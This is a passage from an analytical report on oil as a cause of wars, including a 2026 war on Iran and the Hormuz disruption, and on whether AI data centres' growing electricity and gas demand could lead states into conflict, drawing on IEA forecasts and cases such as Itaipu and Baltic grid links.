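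Within a week of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the United States began sending troops to Saudi Arabia. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq and later authorised the use of force if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by 15 January 1991. A US-led coalition began bombing on 17 January, and in late February it drove the Iraqi army out in a ground campaign that lasted about 100 hours. Kuwait's rulers got their oil fields back, which is strong evidence that the United States did not fight to take Kuwait's oil. But this outcome is also what one would expect if the United States fought to stop Iraq from keeping the oil.

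Higher oil prices posed a modest direct economic danger to the United States. Its net oil imports were about 7 million barrels a day, so a price rise of $10 a barrel would have cost it about $26 billion a year, less than half a percent of its GDP. But the Gulf War also cost the United States fairly little, because other countries, mainly Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany, paid for most of it.

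American leaders also fought because they worried about Iraq's nuclear programme and wanted to show that a state could not simply annex its neighbour. But the United States has not always defended that principle so forcefully. For example, it did nothing to reverse Indonesia's annexation of East Timor in 1976. Without concern about who would control the Gulf's oil, the United States would probably not have sent half a million troops to free Kuwait.

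### Why so many US targets produce oil

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Colgan noted two days later, in Good Authority's *Is oil behind the U.S. attack on Iran?* (2026), that the United States had attacked seven countries since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He counts five of them (Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Venezuela and Syria) as significant oil producers. The other two were Yemen and Somalia. Only about 20 percent of the world's countries meet his threshold of more than 100,000 barrels a day, and he puts the probability that the pattern is a coincidence at less than 1 percent.

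If someone drew seven countries at random from a world in which one in five produces oil, the chance of getting at least five producers would be about 0.5 percent, but this figure depends on some doubtful assumptions. Colgan himself calls Syria a comparatively minor producer. Without Syria the count falls to four, and the chance of drawing at least four producers is about 3 percent. The United States also did not choose its targets at random from the whole world. Several of the attacks were part of the same conflicts with Iran's allies or the Islamic State, and most were in or near the Middle East, where oil is common. If half of all plausible targets produce oil, the chance of getting at least five producers is about 23 percent.

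Colgan considers four explanations in case the pattern is real. One is that the United States is deliberately attacking oil producers to reduce the world's oil supply, which would raise profits for American companies and friendly governments. He doubts this because it would take more planning and coordination than the Trump administration has shown in any other area. The explanation also fits badly with later events, because the war has disrupted exports from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two of the governments that were supposed to benefit.

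Another possibility is that the United States has a different main reason for each attack, but finds a target more attractive if attacking it would also weaken a rival oil producer or give American companies access to its oil. Colgan thinks this fits Venezuela best, because Trump spoke openly about opening its reserves to American companies.

The attacks might also be meant to gain some leverage over China, which imports roughly 10 million barrels of oil a day and had been buying discounted oil from Iran and Venezuela. Without those supplies, China would have to buy more from the United States and its partners. Colgan considers this the most speculative explanation, because the administration has never described such a plan.

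The explanation he finds most persuasive is that oil makes governments more likely to become enemies of the United States. Oil producers are more prone to corruption, autocracy, insurgency and conflict with other states. Some have also seized the property of American oil companies or used oil money to oppose American policy, which Trump has resented for decades. On this account, the United States attacks these governments for behavior that oil helped cause.

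This explanation fits Iran better than some of the other targets. Iran is a revolutionary petrostate, and the evidence of petro-aggression is strongest for governments of that kind. In Nigeria, the United States struck militants, not the government. The explanation also doesn't show why Saudi Arabia, an autocracy that exports more oil than Iran, is an American partner. Colgan accepts that none of his four explanations accounts for every attack.

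### What caused the war on Iran

The United States and Israel had strong reasons to attack Iran that had little to do with oil. Both countries had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the level needed for weapons, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Iran also supported armed groups fighting Israel, including Hezbollah and Hamas, and Iran and Israel had attacked each other directly in 2024.

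Israel's part in the war is good evidence for these other causes. Israel had little to gain from Iran's oil, yet it started the fighting in June 2025 and joined the attack in 2026. The United States had been hostile to Iran's government since the 1979 revolution and was by then a net exporter of petroleum. Both countries would probably have attacked even if they had no interest in oil. *Oil Probably Won't Cause a War with Iran* (Colgan, 2019), written during an earlier confrontation in the Gulf, similarly argues that disputes over oil are most dangerous when they worsen other tensions.

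The war would still count towards Colgan's estimate that a quarter to a half of wars between states are linked to oil. Iran used oil money to fund Hezbollah, which was one of Israel's reasons for attacking, and China's purchases of Iranian oil weakened the sanctions meant to limit the nuclear programme. At least two of the eight mechanisms were present, even though the war would probably have happened without any American or Israeli interest in oil.

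### Oil as a weapon and a casualty

According to Månsson, energy can be the objective of a conflict, a means of harming an opponent, or a contributing cause of conflict when it destabilises a society. Both sides in the Iran war have used oil to harm each other. The disruption to oil supplies has also hurt countries that are not fighting, many of which depend on Gulf oil.

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil supply passed through the Strait of Hormuz. When trading opened after the first attacks, the price of Brent crude, the main international benchmark, briefly rose above $80 a barrel. Iran then closed the strait to most shipping, and by the end of April the price had nearly doubled. In July, Al-Monitor's *Oil tops $90 as Iran warns Hormuz 'will not be safe'* (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had vowed that not a "single drop" of oil or gas would pass.

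Gulf oil exports recovered strongly in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Severe Hormuz Shipping Threat Tests Gulf Oil Export Recovery* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that crude exports rose from 9.5 million barrels a day in August to 13.9 million in September. Ma's *Energy markets are adapting to the Iran war as a 'forever conflict'* (2026) reports that oil shipments from the region exceeded their prewar average during one week in October.

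Crude exports from the Middle East fell again in November, to about 13 million barrels a day, or some 80 percent of the prewar level, according to *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Naharnet. Tankers carry about two-thirds of this oil through the Strait of Hormuz, in a lane near Oman that US forces protect. They travel at night with their location systems switched off. The rest goes through pipelines to ports in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that ships can reach without using the strait.

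Brent cost $96.30 a barrel on 2 December, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). The Associated Press puts oil prices at roughly 30 percent above their prewar level. Importers in Asia pay considerably more than the benchmark price because freight has cost them as much as $37 a barrel, more than five times its prewar cost. High prices have led people to use less oil, and the International Energy Agency expected supply to exceed demand in the last quarter of 2026.

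Iran has stepped up its attacks on shipping. October had 37 confirmed attacks, more than any earlier month of the war, and attackers hit at least 33 vessels in November. Twenty-six seafarers have died since February. In late November the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, claimed to have struck Saudi Arabia's largest refinery (Ship & Bunker, *Supply Shortage Concerns Dominate Crude Trading Following Hormuz, Saudi Strikes*, 2026).

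Iran has an incentive not to go much further. Ma quotes the tracking company TankerTrackers, which compares the situation to mutually assured destruction because Iran could destroy an oil terminal across the Gulf but would risk losing its own terminal on Kharg Island. Attacks on individual tankers pressure the United States with less risk of such retaliation.

The United States has used oil as a weapon too, by blockading Iran's exports. At the start of the war, Iran had 136 million barrels stored outside the region, mostly on tankers off Malaysia and Singapore, which it could keep selling to China. Those stocks have run out. Iran still has oil revenue because China pays with a delay, but that revenue could fall to zero as early as mid-December, which would make it harder for Iran to pay for imports.

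Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group, quoted by Naharnet, thinks the United States expects this pressure to win concessions without another major military campaign. But he warns that Iran may prefer to escalate now rather than wait until its position is even weaker. Japan's leaders reasoned similarly in 1941, although they were running out of fuel and Iran is running out of income. So even if oil did not cause this war, the blockade could still cause a new round of fighting.

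## How much energy AI uses and where it comes from

People who expect AI to bring states into conflict over energy do so mostly because its electricity use is growing fast. Most AI runs in data centres, buildings full of servers that need power for cooling as well as computing. Data centres also run websites, video streaming and ordinary business software, and their operators publish little about how much electricity each use takes, so figures for AI alone are rougher than those for data centres as a whole.

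### Data centres and world electricity use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of its 2026 report on energy and AI). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a one-gigawatt power plant running nonstop produces about 8.8 TWh a year. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026), so data centres used about 1.7 percent of the total.

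The same report on energy and AI projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. In November 2026 the IEA projected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

AI's part of this is growing fastest. Kauf's (2026) IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, show electricity use tripling at AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030 and rising by 40 percent at conventional ones. Combined with the IEA's totals, these growth rates imply that AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 500 TWh in 2030. These figures may slightly understate AI's electricity use, because some AI also runs in conventional data centres.

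| Electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) | Share of world use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | About 170 | About 500 | 1.5% |
| All data centres | 485 | 950–1,000 | 3% |
| World | 28,600 | About 34,000 | 100% |

The world total for 2030 is based on growth of 3.5 percent a year, slightly below the rate in the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026). On these figures, data centres account for about a tenth of the growth in world electricity use. In 2025 the IEA expected industrial motors, air conditioning and electric vehicles each to add more to electricity demand than data centres by 2030.

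Electricity supply is also growing quickly. The IEA expects solar panels to generate about 600 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, and that increase is more than all data centres used in 2025. AI's demand is therefore small compared with changes already under way, though solar power can't run a data centre at night without batteries or another source.

Data centres matter much more in some countries than in the world as a whole. The IEA has projected that they will account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, more than half in Japan, and as much as a fifth in Malaysia.

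### How far the forecasts could be wrong

The IEA's central forecast has hardly changed. In 2025 it estimated that data centres had used 415 TWh in 2024 and projected that they would use 945 TWh in 2030. A year later it raised the 2030 projection to 950 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the 2025 report, says that the only significant revision lowered the near-term figures in the "lift-off" case, in which AI spreads especially fast. Companies can't get the equipment and grid connections to build that quickly.

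Forecasts for later years vary much more. The scenarios in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of the 2025 report, range from about 700 TWh in 2035 if AI spreads slowly to about 1,700 TWh if it spreads fast. The agency now thinks use after 2030 could exceed its central forecast because companies are investing heavily to remove the bottlenecks.

The forecast for 2030 assumes that AI's growth will slow. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, but the forecast tripling over five years requires growth of only about 25 percent a year. If use kept growing by 50 percent a year, AI-focused centres would use about 1,300 TWh in 2030 and all data centres about 1,700 TWh, or roughly 5 percent of the world's electricity. The IEA has good reasons to think that equipment shortages will prevent this, but if companies overcome those shortages quickly, electricity use will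 probably exceed the forecast.

Growth could also fall short. Five large technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. The largest companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, and planned to spend about 75 percent more in 2026. They can no longer pay for all of this from their own funds, so construction would slow if investors lost confidence.

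### Cheaper tasks and heavier use

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, which it calls the fastest improvement in the history of energy. Better chips and software both contributed. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now.

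Electricity use has grown anyway, partly because more people use AI. Major providers reported that their active users had tripled in a year. People are also giving AI more demanding work, such as generating video or acting as an agent, which plans and carries out long tasks without further instructions. These tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

A small number of demanding tasks can therefore cancel out a large gain in efficiency. Suppose a text query takes 1 unit of energy and an agent's task takes 1,000. If agents' tasks replace one in every hundred text queries, the average energy per task rises from 1 unit to about 11 (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000). Even with a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same number of tasks would then use about 10% more energy than before.

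Demand for text alone could hardly account for the growth in electricity use that the IEA expects. According to Kauf, the electricity that data centres already use could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. The forecast depends on agents and other demanding uses becoming common, and on customers finding them worth the price.

AI could also change how much energy the rest of the economy uses. The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1 to 4 percent higher than it would otherwise be. An increase at the upper end of that range would exceed the energy that data centres are likely to use. AI could save energy too, for example by running factories and buildings more efficiently. The IEA estimates that it could save 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 percent of the energy that consumers now use, but only if companies overcome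 obstacles such as a lack of digital skills. Both estimates are uncertain.

### Where the electricity comes from

Most data centres take electricity from the grid, so their power usually comes from whatever plants supply the region. The IEA estimated in 2025 that coal supplied about 30 percent of data centres' electricity worldwide, renewables and natural gas a little over a quarter each, and nuclear power about 15 percent.

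The sources of electricity for data centres vary greatly between countries. The IEA's latest projections for 2030 have gas supplying about 60 percent of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal supplying nearly half in China, and renewables supplying about 70 percent in the European Union (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Europe still generates almost a third of its electricity from fossil fuels, according to the research organisation interface, so a gas shortage can raise costs for data centres there too.

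In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates generates most of its electricity from gas and about a quarter from four nuclear reactors at Barakah. Saudi Arabia relies mainly on gas and oil. Both countries have ambitious plans for AI. In 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually need 5 gigawatts. Running constantly at that level, the campus would use about 44 TWh a year, which is a small part of world demand but roughly a quarter of the electricity the Emirates used that year.

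Technology companies also sign long-term contracts with power producers. Kauf notes that they buy more renewable power this way than any other industry, and have led in contracting for power from existing nuclear plants and planned small reactors. Such contracts can help finance new plants, but they don't guarantee that a data centre always runs on clean power. A company can buy as much solar power over a year as its servers use and still depend on gas at night.

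### If all of the growth ran on gas

Natural gas is the fuel most likely to connect AI with the international energy trade, because power companies can build gas plants in many places and ships can carry it across oceans. An upper limit on how much gas AI could need is easy to estimate.

The IEA projected in 2025 that data centres' annual electricity use would grow by 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030. If gas plants supplied all of that growth and turned half of the energy in their fuel into electricity, they would need 1,060 TWh of gas a year. A cubic metre of gas contains about 10.5 kilowatt-hours, so they would burn roughly 100 billion cubic metres a year.

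The world uses about 4,200 billion cubic metres of gas a year. A little over 550 billion of that is traded as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that tankers can carry it. Even if gas supplied all of the growth, data centres would add only 2.4 percent to world gas use. But the same amount would equal nearly a fifth of the LNG trade, which is a more worrying comparison for countries that import gas by sea.

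The war on Iran is a rough test of what a shortage of that size does. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) puts the temporary loss of LNG at nearly 20 percent of world supply. Power systems mostly coped, though prices rose sharply in Asia and Europe. Demand from data centres would grow over several years, giving producers time to respond. Kaohoon International's *IEA Expects Oil and Gas Demand Set for Growth to 2050* cites an IEA estimate that new LNG projects will supply another 300 billion cubic metres by 2030, three times the upper limit for data centres.

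The newest forecast gives nearly the same increase in electricity use, about 515 TWh between 2025 and 2030, but gas will supply only part of it. Gas recently supplied about 40 percent of the electricity for American data centres. If that share rises to 60 percent while their total use doubles, gas will supply about 80 percent of the added power. If half of the world's growth takes place in the United States and gas supplies a fifth of the growth elsewhere, gas will supply half of the total increase, about 258 TWh. Generating that much electricity takes roughly 50 billion cubic metres of gas, equal to 1.2 percent of world gas use and 9 percent of the LNG trade.

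Very little of that gas would have to cross a border. American plants would burn about 40 billion cubic metres of it, and the United States produces more than 1,000 billion a year and exports more LNG than any other country. Plants elsewhere would need about 10 billion. Even if they imported all of that as LNG, it would be less than 2 percent of the LNG trade.

Less favourable assumptions raise these figures without changing their scale. Small turbines at data centres may convert only 35 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, which would raise the total from 50 to about 70 billion cubic metres of gas. If AI's electricity use instead kept growing by 50 percent a year and gas supplied half of the growth at the original efficiency, data centres would need about 120 billion cubic metres more gas than in 2025, or about 3 percent of world gas use.

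### What holds back supply

AI companies can struggle to get electricity even though the world has plenty of fuel. Chris Preist, who studies the environmental effects of computing at the University of Bristol, calls the problem "a local shortfall, not a global shortfall" in Tom's Hardware's *Massive AI data center buildouts are squeezing energy supplies*. The article also cites a 2025 survey in which 84 percent of data-centre leaders put access to power among their top considerations when choosing a site.

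The shortfalls are local because AI needs so much power in one place. According to the IEA, by 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A data centre's demand can also rise or fall by more than half its capacity within a second, so operators need batteries to protect the grid. According to Kauf, developers are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, and 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people. Many will therefore compete with homes and existing businesses for capacity on the same grid.

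New grid connections often take longer to build than the data centres that need them. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites IEA estimates that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years to build and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Developers also need permits, and residents increasingly oppose new projects because they worry about electricity prices and the environment.

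Some American developers try to avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects in the United States, but the IEA finds that only about a fifth of them have begun clearing land or building. Developers also need spare generators to keep the servers running when a turbine fails or demand jumps. The IEA estimates that they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite plants to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

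Developers who choose this route have to compete for gas turbines. A few companies make most of the large ones, and orders rose 70 percent in 2025, only partly because of data centres. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so the grid can carry it and customers can use it, are also scarce. Wen Yonggang, a data scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Yew and Wen that the United States doesn't make enough of them and depends heavily on imports, including from China. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is scarce too, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

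Grid connections, transmission lines, permits and local opposition are domestic problems, so a government that wants more power for AI can change its planning rules, pay for new lines or compensate residents. It has less control over turbines, transformers and memory chips, which involve foreign suppliers. But these are manufactured goods, so companies can make more if they expect demand to last.

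### American chips and Chinese power

The United States has far more of the advanced chips used for AI than China does, but it struggles to connect them to the grid. China has ample electricity but can't make or buy enough of these chips, partly because of American export controls.

China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, about a third of the world total and 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to Yew and Wen. Under its latest five-year plan, China aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has in total. The IEA expects Chinese electricity demand to grow by 5.5 percent in 2026, or about 580 TWh, which is more than it expects demand from all the world's data centres to grow in five years.

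American technology companies have warned about this difference. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says an "electron gap" with China threatens American leadership in AI. Elon Musk has called electricity the main constraint on AI's growth and predicted that China will eventually have far more computing power than anyone else. Both run or use large American data centres and would benefit from faster permits and more public support for power plants. They therefore have an interest in making the gap sound dangerous, but the long waits for grid connections are real.

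Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows why electricity alone is not enough. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for the research group Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, then estimated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the servers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings contained.

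They concluded that the site runs about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these have as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, an advanced chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the top of the range, it would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

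Horinger's servers need about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Running constantly, they would use 1.5 TWh a year, or 0.014 percent of China's electricity. To match Colossus 2 with the same equipment, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts, 14 times as much power, which would be only 0.2 percent of China's electricity, not counting cooling. But Huawei would also need about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, and it had sold only about 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026.

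Cheap power can compensate for inefficient chips, but it can't increase the number of chips China has. At Horinger, Huawei hardware uses about 2.1 kilowatts to match the computing power of one H100, which uses about 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server. China can afford the extra electricity.

Two sites are too few to show how whole countries compare, but estimates of chip makers' output support the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. High-bandwidth memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. By then, the lower performance of each Huawei chip will also increasingly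 limit the company's total computing power. More electricity wouldn't solve either problem, although China's surplus electricity would become a much greater advantage if the country could get enough good chips.

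## Whether states could fight over electricity as over oil

Several writers have warned that AI could lead to conflict over the resources it needs. Few of them predict war, and most are concerned with resources other than electricity.

### Rivalry, unrest and war

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, write that AI development may become a "new flash point for conflicts", especially over the resources AI needs, such as data centres, chip factories and raw materials. They raise this in a single sentence, as a possibility rather than a finding, and don't mention electricity.

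In *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, Van de Graaf (2025) argues that supplies of electricity and chips will determine how fast AI develops and who controls it. The article describes both rivalry between governments, such as American export controls on chips and Chinese controls on minerals, and disputes within countries. For example, electricity bills became an issue in Virginia's election for governor, and Dublin's grid operator froze new data-centre projects in 2022. Van de Graaf doesn't predict war and considers AI's electricity demand manageable globally.

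The paper that deals most directly with violence, *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* (2025), describes armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan that fund themselves with minerals that may end up in technology companies' supply chains. It also describes opposition to planned data centres from farmers in Spain and from the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Canada. The violence in these examples takes place within countries, and the paper acknowledges that there is little empirical research linking AI's growth to conflict.

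Evidence of rivalry or local unrest does not show that states will go to war. The United States and China can restrict each other's supplies for years without fighting, and a town that blocks a data centre does not make its country more likely to invade a neighbour.

### What a war over electricity would require

None of these works sets out an argument that AI's electricity demand will cause an interstate war. Such an argument would need five premises:

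1. AI's demand for electricity is large compared with the supply.
2. That demand makes states depend on energy that other states hold.
3. Trade, substitutes and new power plants can't meet the demand.
4. Seizing the source would be worth more than it cost.
5. Leaders would choose to seize it.

All five premises have to be true of the same state at the same time. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 3 percent (0.5⁵). They aren't independent, because enormous demand would also make dependence and shortages more likely. But someone who finds each premise fairly plausible should still find the conclusion much less plausible.

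Data centres' demand for electricity is large in some places but not worldwide. The IEA expects them to use only about 3 percent of the world's electricity even in 2030. But they already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and, according to Van de Graaf, about a quarter of Virginia's. Forecasts for 2030 could be badly wrong, since the highest published estimate is nearly seven times the lowest. Still, Ireland and Virginia are short of grid capacity, which they can't get by taking another country's energy.

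### How electricity differs from oil

States have worried about oil because a few countries hold much of it and its owners can store, ship and sell it almost anywhere. Some fuels for power plants share these features, but electricity itself mostly does not.

| | Concentration | Storage | Long-distance trade | Substitutes | Ease of seizure | Revenue to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | High: the Middle East has about half of reserves | Easy, for months or years | By tanker, almost anywhere | Few in the short run, mainly in transport | Varies: remote fields are easier to hold | Very high |
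| Natural gas | High: Russia, Iran and Qatar have about half of reserves | Possible, but expensive | By pipeline or as LNG | Coal, nuclear power and renewables | Harder: needs pipelines or LNG plants | High |
| Uranium | High: Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths | Very easy, for years | Easy, because volumes are tiny | Other mines and other power sources | Mines are easy to hold, but the ore needs processing | Low |
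| Hydropower | Depends on rivers and terrain | Behind the dam, often for months | Only as electricity | Other power plants | Possible near a border, but dams are vulnerable | High for a few small exporters |
| Grid electricity | Low: nearly every country generates its own | Mostly hours, in batteries | By cable, mainly between neighbours | Many ways to generate it | Hard: plants need working grids and customers | Usually low |

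Most of the world's uranium comes from a few countries, but concentration alone doesn't make a resource worth a war. A large reactor needs only about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, so a country can store several years' supply. The world mines roughly 60,000 tonnes of uranium a year, worth $12 billion at $200 a kilogram. At $60 a barrel, a year's oil from a single field producing a million barrels a day is worth almost twice as much.

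Little electricity crosses a border. According to the IEA's *Electricity Market Report* (2020), countries imported 728 TWh in 2018, about 2.8 percent of world supply. The share was 9.1 percent in Europe but 0.6 percent in Asia. By contrast, well over half of the world's oil crosses a border.

Electricity is harder to trade between countries than oil. Its supply has to match demand at every moment, so a country can't stock up when power is cheap. Long power lines are expensive and lose some of the electricity they carry. Countries that join their grids also have to coordinate them closely, because a fault in one can cause a blackout in the other. Power can still travel far. China sends it thousands of kilometres from its interior to its coastal cities, which is easier because a single government can plan the whole route.

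### States that import gas

A state can generate all its own electricity and still depend on foreign fuel. *Dawn of the Electric World Order* (Mackenzie and Sahay, 2026) reports that three-quarters of the world's people live in countries that are net importers of fossil fuels. Together these countries spend $1.7 trillion a year on imported fuel. The premise that AI makes states depend on others is therefore strongest for a country that powers its data centres with imported gas.

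The loss of LNG during the war on Iran showed how such countries cope. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that several Asian and European countries burned more coal, while growing renewable generation and extra LNG from other exporters eased the shortage. In the second quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity cost over 30 percent more in the European Union and Japan than a year earlier. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which are less able to pay high prices, had to use less electricity.

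Mackenzie and Sahay add that many importers had to choose between sending gas to power plants and to fertiliser factories. Some responded by trying to reduce their future fuel imports. Nigeria's imports of Chinese solar equipment in March were more than five times those of a year earlier, and a Vietnamese conglomerate moved to replace a planned LNG project with renewables.

None of these importers attacked a gas exporter, but this is weak evidence of restraint. Bangladesh lacked the means, and capturing Qatar's gas fields would not have reopened the Strait of Hormuz. The episode is better evidence of which countries can replace lost gas. Rich countries paid to replace it, while poor ones went without some electricity, so the countries with the greatest need were also the least able to fight for more.

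### Moving the data centre to the power

An oil importer has to bring the oil to its cars, but a company can build a data centre beside a foreign dam or solar farm and send the results home. Kumar (2026), in *Moving to the source*, estimates that optical fibre costs about €14,000 to €43,000 per kilometre to build, while a high-voltage power line costs €300,000 to €2 million. If the power is 1,000 km from the customers, a fibre link would cost at most €43 million and a power line at least €300 million. Kumar notes that power lines also cost more to maintain.

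Using a distant data centre makes little difference to users. A signal takes about 25 milliseconds to travel 5,000 km through fibre, while an AI model often takes several seconds to produce an answer. The delay matters even less during training, when no user is waiting for an answer.

Companies can also look for what the Atlantic Council's *Powering data centers in emerging markets* (2026) calls stranded power, which is electricity that nobody can otherwise use economically, often because it is too far from demand. A country with stranded power can sell computing to foreigners even if it has no transmission line to export the electricity.

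Companies have not spread their data centres around the world in this way. The Atlantic Council cites an estimate that the United States, China and Europe received almost 85 percent of investment in the largest data centres in 2024. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that companies cluster AI data centres in ways that strain regional grids. Data centres also need water, skilled workers and land, and some governments require certain data to stay in their country.

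Computing abroad also creates a new kind of dependence, because the host government could shut down the data centre or take it over. A government may therefore insist on keeping military and other sensitive work at home. But that work would probably need only a small part of the electricity, and companies could still do much of the rest abroad.

### A dam that two countries share

The Itaipu dam, on the Paraná River between Brazil and Paraguay, is a test of what happens when AI uses power that a stronger neighbour has been buying. A 1973 treaty entitles each country to half of the dam's electricity, and Paraguay has sold Brazil much of its surplus. The treaty grew out of a border dispute. Brazil sent troops to the disputed area in 1965, but the two countries agreed the next year to share the river's power, and the reservoir later flooded much of the area.

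De Lira (*Paraguai anuncia acordo para projeto privado americano de IA usar energia*) reported in October 2026 that the American company Crusoe and the Paraguayan developer Araico planned to build AI infrastructure in Paraguay, using power at a special price. A data complex near the Itaipu dam's substation is due to start operating in 2027, according to Fafá (2026, *IA entra na conta da negociação de Itaipu*). Fantin (2026, *Como o acordo EUA-Paraguai em Itaipu afeta a energia no Brasil*) reported that the US-Paraguay deal on Itaipu reduces the electricity available to Brazil and affects what Brazilians pay.

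Brazil responded cautiously, waiting for its embassy in Asunción to assess the agreements (webindia123, *Brazil reviews US-Paraguay deal on Itaipu energy for AI projects*, 2026). By December it had ruled out pressuring Paraguay (webindia123, *Brazil rules out pressuring Paraguay over US data centre deal*, 2026). In Paraguay, workers at the state electricity company complained that the terms and the benefit to the country were unclear (Ríos, *Acuerdo entre empresa estadounidense y la Itaipú*, 2026).

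Brazil has limited reason to take a harder line. Itaipu generates roughly 70 TWh a year, so Brazil could lose at most Paraguay's half, 35 TWh, which is less than 5 percent of Brazil's electricity use. The actual loss would be smaller because Paraguay already uses part of its half. Brazil can build more wind and solar power. But this case is a fairly easy test, since the two countries have a working treaty and the United States supports the deal.

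### Power lines across borders

Russia stopped selling electricity to Finland in May 2022, days before Finland applied to join NATO. Imports from Russia had met about a tenth of Finland's demand. Finland bought more power from Sweden and brought a new nuclear reactor into service, and it joined NATO the following year.

*The geopolitics of renewable energy* (Overland, 2019) gives several reasons why cutting off electricity is usually a poor weapon. An exporter that withholds oil can keep it or sell it elsewhere, which is much harder with wind or solar power. Neighbours that trade electricity in both directions would both suffer from a cut-off. An importer can also build its own power plants if imports become too risky, so an exporter that makes threats may lose its customer.

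Overland cites a study that identified 38 cases of energy sanctions between 1938 and 2017, all involving oil, gas or coal. The study left out electricity because states had so rarely used it this way. They may have rarely cut off electricity because doing so doesn't work, or because few of them have had a customer to cut off. If the second explanation is right, cutoffs could become more common if electricity trade grew, which the WTO's *Supporting the renewable electricity transition through trade* recommends to balance supplies of wind and solar power.

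Scholars disagree about whether renewable power will make energy relations more peaceful. Vakulchuk, Overland and Scholten (2020), in *Renewable energy and geopolitics*, divide the literature into a "reduced conflict" camp, which expects countries to become more self-sufficient, and a "renewed conflict" camp, which expects new quarrels over minerals, cyberattacks and grids. Writers in both camps worry about some effects of linking national grids. Germany has already had disputes with its neighbours because its surplus wind power flowed into their grids without their agreement.

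Until February 2025, Russia controlled the grid that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania belonged to, so it could have disconnected them without warning. The three countries spent years building connections to the rest of Europe before they left the Russian system. In December 2024, a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, and Finnish authorities boarded a tanker they suspected of dragging its anchor across it. NATO increased its patrols in the Baltic Sea a few weeks later. A confrontation over a damaged cable could become a militarized dispute, but neither side would be trying to capture electricity.

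### What a captor gains

Russia captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Before the war, its six reactors supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. According to New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026), the plant has been in cold shutdown since 2022 but still needs outside power to cool its nuclear fuel.

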